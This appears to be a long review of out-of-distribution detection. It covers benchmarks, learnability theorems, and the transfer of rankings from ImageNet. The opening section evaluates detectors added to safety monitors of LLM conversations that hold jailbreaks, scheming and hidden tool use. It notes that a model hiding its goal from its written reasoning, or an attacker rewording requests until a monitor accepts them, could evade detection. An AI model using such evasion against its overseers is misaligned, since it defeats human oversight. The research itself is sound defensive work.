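The instruction-tuned models transferred worst. When asked to rate how well a conversation followed a set of rules, the Gemma 2 9B version caught some of every kind of failure, including 33% of the jailbreaks. The other five models caught no failures at the same false-alarm rate. Occasional very bad ratings for safe conversations can cause this, because they force the threshold so low that almost nothing crosses it. The ensemble did no better than a single classifier on Gemma 2 9B because its five members' outputs were too similar.

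Some of the gain from Mahalanobis distance may also come from choosing the best version on the test data. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of extracting activations on Gemma 2 9B. The version they adopted uses the safety classifier's activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word), and it raised their overall average by 6.0 points, while the other five raised it by 0.5 to 1.8. The last token is a sensible choice because the classifier bases its verdict on it, and the same version improved the average on all six models. But these comparisons all use the same seven failures, so testing on an eighth failure would provide stronger evidence.

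The gain also depends on how many false alarms a user will tolerate. When the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, adding both detectors raised Feng and colleagues' overall average only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

An OOD detector may flag a harmless conversation just because it is new. MOOD includes one test of this, a set of safe conversations translated into Swahili. The Gemma 2 9B classifier flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised that to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. The same Mahalanobis combination caught just 1.8% of the insecure code, so its measure of unfamiliarity has little to do with how harmful a conversation could be.

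Suppose a service handles 10,000 safe conversations, of which 100 are in Swahili and the rest resemble the training data. The Mahalanobis combination would raise about 99 false alarms on the familiar conversations and 98 on the Swahili ones, so a new kind of harmless use that makes up 1% of traffic would roughly double the number of false alarms.

Feng and colleagues cut the detector's false-alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall, by adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit it. This fix works once someone has noticed the new kind of conversation and confirmed that it is harmless. It doesn't show how many false alarms the next unfamiliar language or subject will cause.

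### Would broader training do the same job?

Commercial safety classifiers train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, which might make them better at catching new ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus six of the seven failures, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for each failure. On Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original classifier with both detectors. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden use of tools, but only to 1.9% on insecure code.

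Some of this improvement comes from overlap between the test sets. Training on hidden tool use alone raised recall on missing or failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To allow for this overlap, Feng and colleagues also trained six separate classifiers, each with one extra failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The single broadly trained classifier did much better than this group on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most of the other failures. They conclude that diverse data won't reliably solve the problem.

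That comparison is somewhat unfair to diverse training. Each of the six classifiers is allowed to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier is limited to 1%. Feng and colleagues also don't report results for adding an OOD detector to a broadly trained classifier, which would be the closest setup to what a company might use. The gain from the detector could be smaller or larger there than in MOOD.

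MOOD differs from real deployments in other ways too. Feng and colleagues controlled what the classifiers learned about safety, but not what the base models had read during pre-training, which probably included accounts of jailbreaks and flattery. They built five of the seven test sets themselves, and in the scheming examples the assistant reveals a hidden goal in its written reasoning. A model that kept its goal out of its reasoning could be much harder to catch. The benchmark also has no attacker who adapts to the detector, and its only harmless unfamiliar data are translations of ordinary conversations. A company could estimate false alarms better by running a detector silently on several months of its own traffic and having people check a sample of what it flags, although there might still be too few rare failures to measure recall.

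## Can theory guarantee that a detector will work on unseen kinds of input?

Experiments can test a detector only on kinds of unfamiliar input that someone has thought of and collected. A mathematical proof could in principle cover the rest. Several groups have worked out when such proofs are possible, but all of their guarantees depend on assumptions about where the OOD inputs come from.

### One threshold on a line

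Suppose every input is a single number, and the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector gives higher scores to numbers closer to 0, and its threshold accepts the 95% of ID inputs between −1.96 and 1.96. The detector rejects all OOD inputs if they lie between 4 and 5, but accepts all of them if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the second case, FPR95 is 100% and AUROC is 37%, worse than guessing, because the OOD numbers tend to be closer to 0 than the ID numbers.

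A different detector could reject the 5% of ID inputs closest to 0 and accept everything else. It would catch about 6% of the OOD numbers between −1 and 1, but none between 4 and 5. Better training can change which region of inputs a detector accepts, but any useful detector has to accept some region. If OOD data may come from anywhere, some OOD distribution lies wholly inside that region.

The false-alarm rate is easier to guarantee than the detection rate. Suppose a detector scores 999 ID inputs that were not used to build it, then rejects any new input that scores below the 50th lowest of them. If the new input is also ID, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores, ignoring ties, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The share of OOD inputs the detector will catch can't be calculated this way, because it depends on a distribution nobody has sampled.

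### Every score has a blind spot

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that a detector can do no better than chance on some other distribution, even if it uses the exact ID distribution P. The result covers any score that turns an input into a single number, provided that different inputs share the same score throughout a range of scores that ID inputs produce with positive probability. For any such score, there is a distribution Q, different from P, whose inputs produce the same distribution of scores. The detector then rejects equal shares of P and Q at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

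The proof changes which inputs produce each score while keeping the frequency of each score the same. In one example, an ID input is a pair of independent standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the score is their probability density, which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. Moving every point onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin leaves the scores the same, so the detector can't distinguish the two sources. Someone who plotted a hundred of the new points would notice the line, but a detector has to classify each input separately.

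The theorem shows that for every score there is some Q that the score cannot detect, but not that a single Q is undetectable by all scores. In the example, the score |x₁ − x₂| would separate the two sources perfectly, since it is zero everywhere on the diagonal, but it would not detect a source that changed only x₁ + x₂.

The Q in the general proof also contains only inputs that could occur in the ID data. If ID and OOD inputs never overlap, a detector that knows P exactly can reject everything with zero density under P and make no mistakes. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a detector trained on photographs of animals and vehicles would accept house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute failures like that to errors in estimating P and show that very small errors can be enough to cause them.

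Suppose the ID data are spread evenly over a million possible images, the OOD data are spread evenly over 10,000 others, and a model wrongly gives the OOD images 1% of the total probability. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million, while each ID image has 0.99 in a million. The model ranks every OOD image above every ID image, so its AUROC is 0%, even though 99% of the images it generates are ID images.

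Something similar may happen in real models. An image generator trained on pictures of clothing gave probabilities that separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 9.7%. Training the same design to also give digits low probability raised the AUROC to 100% and hardly changed the average log-likelihood of clothing, which went from −1,550 to −1,562. The design was capable of good detection, but the training that achieved it used the OOD data, in this case the digits.

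### What a learner can find out from ID data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied learning algorithms rather than a fixed score. They asked whether an algorithm that sees only ID examples can find a good detector. The exact statements below come from the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

The setup consists of a set of permitted pairs of ID and OOD distributions and a set of detectors from which the algorithm chooses. Detection is learnable if, for every permitted pair, the algorithm's expected error after n ID examples is within ε(n) of the error of the best detector in the set, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The error includes ID inputs assigned to the wrong class. A parallel definition uses AUROC instead of error.

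OOD detection is not learnable if every pair of ID and OOD distributions is allowed and the algorithm has at least two different accept-or-reject rules to choose from. The main obstacle is overlap, where some inputs can be either ID or OOD. Suppose ID inputs are A or B with equal probability, and OOD inputs are always B. If one input in ten is OOD, accepting B gives an error rate of 10% and rejecting it gives 45%. If nine in ten are OOD, the error rates are 90% and 5%. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule is better.

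AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but overlap between ID and OOD inputs is still a problem. Suppose the ID data are the same as before and the OOD inputs are either all A or all B. A score that ranks A as less ID-like gets an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second. The opposite ranking reverses these figures, and a tie gives 50% in both cases. A learner that knew the OOD source could always get 75%, but the ID data don't show which source it will face.

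Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable for a set of detectors if the set has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), contains, for each possible input, at least one rule that rejects it, and has no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. For fully connected neural networks, including those with softmax, temperature-scaled or energy scores, they show that a large enough network makes detection learnable without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

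Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. If the only assumption is that the sources don't overlap, any image absent from the training set might be OOD, so the safe rule is to accept only exact copies of training images. If ID data were spread evenly over N images, this rule would need about 3N training images to accept 95% of new ID images.

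A more useful theorem assumes that inputs are bounded and that only finitely many ID distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable under the error measure exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector in the set is close to the best possible on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that may accompany them. Checking this condition requires first specifying those OOD distributions.

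### Assumptions that make detection possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) thought these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors often work. They distinguish two standards. Detection is uniformly learnable if the same number of ID examples is enough for every permitted pair of distributions, and non-uniformly learnable if the number may depend on the pair. The table shows what they prove about several assumptions.

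| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
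| The same, and the ID data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Numbers between 0 and 1 can illustrate the first row. Suppose the ID data is spread evenly over all of them except one unknown number, and every OOD input is that number. No finite sample of ID data is enough to identify the missing number. Garov and Chaudhuri use detectors that each reject a single number to disprove Fang and colleagues' 2022 conjecture that detection is learnable whenever the set of detectors is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and contains a perfect one.

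If every OOD input is known to be more than some distance τ from every ID input, a detector can safely accept any input within τ of a training example. For example, if τ is 0.5 and there is a training example at 3, the detector accepts everything from 2.5 to 3.5. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training examples fill in the ID region. But if the true gap is only 0.1, the detector may accept OOD inputs, and nobody can tell from the ID examples that the assumed gap was too large.

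This algorithm is close to the k-nearest-neighbours detector with k set to 1. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbours method also has a guarantee when there is a gap and the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. But the usual 95% threshold isn't necessarily related to the size of the gap. The detector also measures distance between a network's features, so the gap has to exist in those features. It can't distinguish two obviously different pictures if the network maps them to the same features.

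### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that this last problem is built into detectors based on ordinary classifiers. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from a new distribution, and training a classifier gives no reason to expect either score to indicate this.

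In a small demonstration, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Telling these classes apart doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they used dogs as the OOD data, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

They then tried to measure how much of the error on ImageNet comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on both ID and OOD features, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the usual 1,000, the irreducible error was over 5 points of AUROC even for the largest model tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on a huge collection of internet images.

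"Irreducible" is too strong here, because a nonlinear detector can outperform a linear classifier. If the ID features lie between −1 and 1, and half the OOD features are at −3 and half at 3, no linear score can exceed an AUROC of about 50%, but distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle gives a useful estimate of what the features contain, but it can't prove that every feature-based method must fail.

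A second experiment gives better evidence that detectors need information about the OOD data. Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose between 32 and 256 feature directions and discarded the rest, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. The features already contained the necessary information, but irrelevant directions had obscured it. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, so information about one OOD source could not replace information about another.

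Logit-based scores confused ID and OOD inputs in both directions. Some ID pictures in ImageNet show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier uncertain, and the scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, networks often had high confidence on pictures of striped textures, and the scores detected that category at close to chance. Across 14 image models and three OOD sources, softmax averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, FPR95 was 95% to 96% on sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% on pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

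On iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 70%, more than twice what Krumpl and colleagues found for their baseline network. The studies may have used different images or different trained weights. The striped textures were one category of many, so they show that a confident failure can happen but don't measure how often.

### Do the usual remedies help?

Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. One was to train a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about example outliers. This improved detection on most OOD datasets but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced classification accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes. A user might well want the network to recognise such pictures.

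Adding an "other" class had similar limits. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It could reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A third approach measures uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by comparing several networks. This uncertainty shrinks with more in-distribution data, but more data about known classes does not make unknown classes less likely to appear. In a test with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

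Modelling the ID data directly does not solve the problem either. In one of their examples, the ID numbers follow a standard normal distribution and the OOD numbers follow the same curve centred on 2. Scoring each number by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating lower numbers as more ID-like gives 92.1%, the highest possible for this pair. But if the OOD numbers are centred on −2 instead, the second score's AUROC falls to 7.9%, while the first's stays at 85.5%. The second score is therefore the better choice for someone who knows that faults always produce high readings, but the first is better for someone who expects faults in both directions.

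Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID),

where the two terms are the densities of x under the OOD and ID distributions. The top term requires an assumption about the OOD data, so the "right question" has no answer until someone makes one. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend this approach openly. They propose choosing an explicit stand-in for the OOD distribution and scoring inputs by the likelihood ratio, which they regard as a principled method and not a patch for failed density models.

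In the 2026 study of leaked memos, Balachandran replied to the "wrong questions" argument by calling the two findings complementary. Li and colleagues describe a conceptual limit, while the leak was a flaw in one test that better design could remove. A large gap between an oracle and a detector need not be permanent, since removing the leaked memos cut the oracle's lead over the better distance-based detector from 36.6 points to 4.8.

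The argument establishes that uncertainty and distance are proxies, which rules out a general guarantee, but a proxy can still be useful. Doctors can use fever as a sign of infection, even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes, because they know roughly how often the two occur together in their patients. A detector's users need the same kind of evidence about their own inputs.

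### How much do worst cases matter in practice?

Worst-case theorems may have little bearing on the inputs people actually encounter. No algorithm can learn every conceivable classification task, but image classifiers still work because real images have structure. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed for similar reasons, because real data and benchmarks may have properties that make detection easier and test inputs may be closer to average cases than to worst ones. This is a good reason not to read the theorems as predictions of failure. They don't give a failure rate, and an AUROC of 90% on several natural OOD sources is evidence of how well a detector works on those sources.

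However, a classifier's developers can check whether it has found the right structure by testing it on new examples from the same source as the training data. Testing an OOD detector also requires examples of the OOD inputs it will face, which its developers usually don't have.

Blind spots also occur outside contrived mathematical examples. Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain grey image in Bitterwolf and colleagues' test, and Gutbrod and colleagues' instrument classifier was more confident about robotic tools than about familiar ones. Nobody designed those images to fool a detector. The worst case becomes much more relevant when an attacker can search for it, for instance by rewording a harmful request until a monitor accepts it.

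### Naming the family of OOD inputs

Researchers making an empirical claim about unseen inputs therefore have to specify the family of OOD inputs it covers. No experiment can support a claim as broad as "This detector recognises unfamiliar images". But researchers can test the claim "This detector recognises photographs of animal species absent from training, taken with the same kinds of camera", because they can draw a sample of such photographs.

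The description of a family of unseen inputs has to be independent of the detector's results. If the family is defined as "images far from the training data in this network's features", a distance-based detector is almost guaranteed to succeed. A proof can be based on such a gap in feature space, but an experimenter then needs separate evidence that the inputs of interest have that gap.

It should also be clear whether the claim concerns the average or the worst member of the family. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the pictures from each of 99 species and none from the hundredth. If all the species are equally common, it catches 98% on average, but its worst-case rate is zero. A guarantee about the average requires a stated frequency for each kind of input, while a worst-case guarantee requires an assumption that holds for every member, such as a minimum gap.

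Once the family is fixed, testing a detector on a random sample of its species can support a claim about the untested species. A plain grey frame from a broken camera is outside that family, however many species the experiment included, so it needs a separate test.

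## Do results in other parts of machine learning carry over better?

Image classification is a useful comparison because it shares many datasets and networks with OOD detection, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether its results hold on new data. Accuracy often changes a lot, but the ranking of the networks changes much less, at least when the networks differ widely in accuracy and the new pictures also come from the web.

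### New test images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about ten years. Designers tended to keep whatever raised the score, so their networks might have become adapted to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and 10,000 for ImageNet from Flickr, choosing pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then ran each trained classifier on both the old and new images.

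Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the networks barely changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Network | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
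| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The published accuracies were badly wrong for the new images, but anyone using them to choose between two clearly different networks would still have picked the better one. PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart before they changed order.

The more accurate networks lost less accuracy on the new test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If overuse of the old images had caused the drop, later networks should have lost the most, because their designers had more earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder.

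A small change in how images are selected can make a test set harder. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes three new test sets drawn from the same pool of candidate images. Crowd workers had picked out the images that showed a given class, and the sets differed in the average share of workers who had picked each image. Incorrect labels were removed from all three. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on the set with the lowest share, 3.2 points lower on the next and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest.

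The test set with the 11.8-point drop was designed to match the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had introduced a bias. After they remeasured how often workers picked the images and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. Their correction changes the explanation for the lower accuracy but gives no reason to doubt that the models kept their order.

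### A dataset designed to be different

Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that differed from ImageNet in almost everything except size. ImageNot has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 examples each. The classes are nouns from WordNet, and the pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of over 5 billion captioned images from the web. For each class, a language model selected pictures whose captions resembled the noun's dictionary definition. No person checked the labels, so they are much less reliable than ImageNet's. A network trained to tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures was right 97% of the time.

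Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine influential network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they could have kept adjusting a network until it had the same rank on ImageNot. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget.

The nine designs ranked in the same order by accuracy on both datasets, although accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and only from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. The best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative accuracies of all nine designs had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets.

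Nine designs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so this agreement is very unlikely to be chance. But designs that span a decade of progress are easier to rank than close competitors. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design three times on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. So their study is strong evidence that large improvements carry over, but much weaker evidence about small ones.

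### Pictures that did not come from the web

ImageNot still shares an important feature with ImageNet, since both consist of pictures that people had put on the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned and tested them on each of six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes, such as diagnosing eye disease or counting wild animals.

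Across all the networks, better ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results on the new tasks. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, most of the benefit disappeared. Ten extra points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six tasks, about one point on animals in camera-trap photographs, and about three points on proteins in human cells.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt could rule out the possibility that the trend on the eye-disease task was flat only because the task was too easy to leave room for improvement. The winning entry in a public competition had scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, where 1 is perfect. With extra data and more varied training images, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896. The larger ResNet-152, which has higher ImageNet accuracy, scored 0.890 after the same changes.

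These results are compatible with ImageNot's. The pictures came from a different source, and the range of networks was also different, since a 70% cut-off excludes AlexNet. Either difference could explain why ImageNet accuracy became less useful for choosing a network.

### Why the order can hold when accuracy falls

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each network j has a single skill s_j, each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty in a particular way, the network's accuracy is

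Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A network with more skill is more accurate on every test set, however hard the images are.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and two networks have skills of 1 and 1.5. On a test set with mean difficulty 0, they get 76% and 86% right. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 64% and 76%. Both lose accuracy, but the better one loses less and stays ahead, which matches the pattern Recht and colleagues found. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

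Another explanation is that better classifiers mostly get the same images right as weaker ones, plus some more. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and measured how often the less accurate classifier was right about an image that the more accurate one got wrong. This happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

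That overlap makes the order harder to reverse. Suppose one network gets 70% of images right and another gets 75%. If the weaker network alone is right on 3% of the images, the stronger alone is right on 8%. To reverse the order, a new test set would have to make the first kind of image more than 2.7 times as common relative to the second. If the two networks instead made their mistakes independently, the shares would be 17.5% and 22.5%, and 1.29 times would be enough.

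Mania and Sra construct a similar example with three classifiers that make independent mistakes and have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. A shift no larger than the one between the old and new ImageNet test sets can change these to 65%, 57% and 83%, which puts the first classifier ahead of the second.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) proves a related result for an artificial two-class problem. When each classifier's accuracy on new data is plotted against its accuracy on old data, on a suitably stretched scale, the points fall close to a straight line. The proof requires the data to shift in a random direction that is independent of the classifiers.

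### Why detector rankings may be more fragile

None of these studies tested OOD detectors, so any explanation of why detector rankings reverse so often is an inference. On Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on house numbers but lost on photographs of places. If each detector had a single level of skill, the same one would win on both. One explanation, based on the skill model, is that detectors use different evidence, such as the size of the logits or distance in feature space, and unfamiliar inputs can differ from the training data in one respect but not another. Two detectors with similar averages may therefore catch quite different inputs.

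Researchers could test this idea by adapting Mania and Sra's measurement. They would set both detectors to accept 95% of ID inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs that only the weaker detector rejects. If that share is much larger than the corresponding share for classifiers, a change of OOD data could easily reverse the detectors' ranking.

Whether a model can train on the new data may also matter. Every network in the ImageNot experiment trained on ImageNot before its test, whereas a post-hoc detector normally sees no examples of the OOD data it will face. Language models offer a partial parallel. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two collections of mathematics problems, when they took the tests directly, but the rankings agreed much better after each model had adapted to the task.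 Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from differences in how familiar the tasks were to each model.

But part of the contrast between classifiers and detectors may come from the methods researchers chose to compare. The best classifier in the ImageNot study was 28 points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, ASH led plain softmax by only 2.2 points of AUROC on near-OOD data. Rankings of classifiers might look just as fragile if their accuracies were that close, as the results above 70% in Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt's study suggest. A fairer comparison would use classifiers whose accuracies are as close together as the AUROCs of leading detectors.

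### What a score needs before it supports a conclusion

In Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, two philosophers of science treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a psychological test. On their account, a score supports a substantial conclusion only together with assumptions that somebody has to state and defend. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions and I is the inference. Like Shadish and colleagues, they attach validity to the inference and not to the test.

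Their main example is inferring progress in image classification from lower error rates on ImageNet. This inference has three parts, each with its own assumptions.

It is valid to generalise from the test images to all the images that the same procedure could have produced if the test data are independent of the models, form a random sample from one distribution and are numerous enough. ImageNet has enough images, but years of reuse make it harder to assume that they are independent of the models, even though Recht and colleagues found little sign that this reuse favoured later networks. Nobody can directly test whether the images are a random sample from one distribution, and the way people selected them gives some reason to doubt it. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, argue that selecting pictures by looking at them favours stereotyped examples of a class. When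 they rebuilt ImageNet by searching captions instead, networks trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version.

Extrapolating from ImageNet to other image-classification benchmarks requires performance to be similar on other relevant datasets, and scores on one metric to be informative about scores on others. Error rates clearly differ between datasets, but the ranking of networks largely holds. Rankings are also fairly stable across metrics, although small leads among the best networks are less reliable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced improved labels and found that accuracy on the old and new labels rose together for the less accurate half of the networks, but that the relationship weakened among the best.

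Conceptualisation means generalising from a set of benchmarks to the task they stand for. It requires the benchmark to capture what matters about the task, the data to represent the classes properly and the metric to reflect good performance. Much of the evidence here is argument rather than measurement. For example, ImageNet gives each picture one label, although about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. The original competition allowed for this by counting an answer as correct if any of its five guesses matched the label. If a picture of a dog sitting in a street is labelled "miniature schnauzer", an answer of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is therefore correct, while an answer of two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is wrong.

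Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere, but that ImageNet rankings can support a claim about progress. The camera-trap and eye-disease results suggest limiting that claim to large differences between networks or to pictures from the web.

The three steps correspond roughly to statistical conclusion validity, external validity and construct validity. Internal validity needs separate attention, since a new method can score higher than an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

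### Threats in the wider field

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that criticised evaluation in areas from computer vision to recommender systems. It distinguishes two ways a result can carry over. One method's advantage over another may hold on a new problem, as when ResNets beat the older VGG networks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Or progress in general may carry over, so that whatever improves results on one problem tends to improve them on another.

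One detector's advantage over another can carry over to a new dataset even when the overall ranking of detectors does not. Temperature scaling, for example, beat plain softmax on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the overall rankings on the two datasets had little in common.

The table gives an example of each main threat to external validity that Liao and colleagues describe.

| Threat | Example |
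|---|---|
| The metric differs from the real goal | People sometimes rank translation systems differently from BLEU, an automatic score |
| A comparison with humans omits context | Contests judge translations sentence by sentence, which hides mistakes that only the whole text reveals |
| Models use a shortcut in the data | Classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on visible chest drains, a treatment for the condition |
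| Conditions change | A pneumonia classifier from one hospital may fail at another with different equipment and patients |
| The data neglect some groups | Face-recognition benchmarks contained few darker or female faces, which hid failures on them |

When researchers removed the pictures that showed chest drains, which had served as a shortcut, performance fell by over 20% on clinically important groups of patients. Testing on more than one dataset can expose such problems, but many papers use few. Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% of a random sample of 103 papers from major conferences used three datasets or fewer.

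Large models add a further difficulty, because few researchers can afford to train one repeatedly. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines the cheaper designs that people use instead. The most common is to experiment on small models and extrapolate. This can work very well. The developers of a model with 67 billion parameters, for example, accurately predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But they trained the larger model in a similar way to the smaller ones, and such predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of the training process change. Small models also can't be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. Someone therefore eventually has to test a small-model result on a larger model to establish that it holds at that scale.

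In Feng and colleagues' experiments with monitors for harmful conversations, OOD detectors improved results on the two smaller Gemma 2 models, but the gain almost vanished on the largest. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong prediction, even if the cause was poor training settings rather than size. Researchers similarly often use CIFAR-10 as a substitute for ImageNet because it takes less compute, but it was a poor substitute for ranking detectors.

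König and colleagues discuss two other study designs that can threaten external validity. Some researchers look for patterns across public models from different developers. If more mathematical training data helps one family of models and harms another, the average effect may not describe either family. Other researchers treat a single training run as many small experiments, for example by comparing how well a model remembers documents that were and were not in its training data. The result is an average over documents, which may be a poor guide to any particular document.

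Using a substitute for the original training procedure can threaten construct validity, because the experiment may measure a different effect from the one in question. For example, privacy researchers often can't repeat a model's original training, so they fine-tune it on sensitive text several times over. The model then tends to memorise more than it would after seeing the text once during pre-training.

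### Is this detector state of the art?

Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure has four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. For example, someone might infer that ASH is the state of the art because it ranked first among 19 post-hoc detectors on near-OOD data in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, with an AUROC of 78.2%.

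"State of the art" might mean first place in that table or the best available detector for image classifiers. The second is a claim about ranking, so for it to be true, ASH's lead has to hold elsewhere, but the figure of 78.2% doesn't.

Generalisation requires ASH's lead to be larger than the variation between test samples and between retrained networks. Every detector must also be tuned equally well, without using the test images. Extrapolation requires ASH to keep its lead with other networks, training recipes, ID data, OOD data and metrics. For conceptualisation, the OOD images must really be unfamiliar, and AUROC must reflect what users need from a detector.

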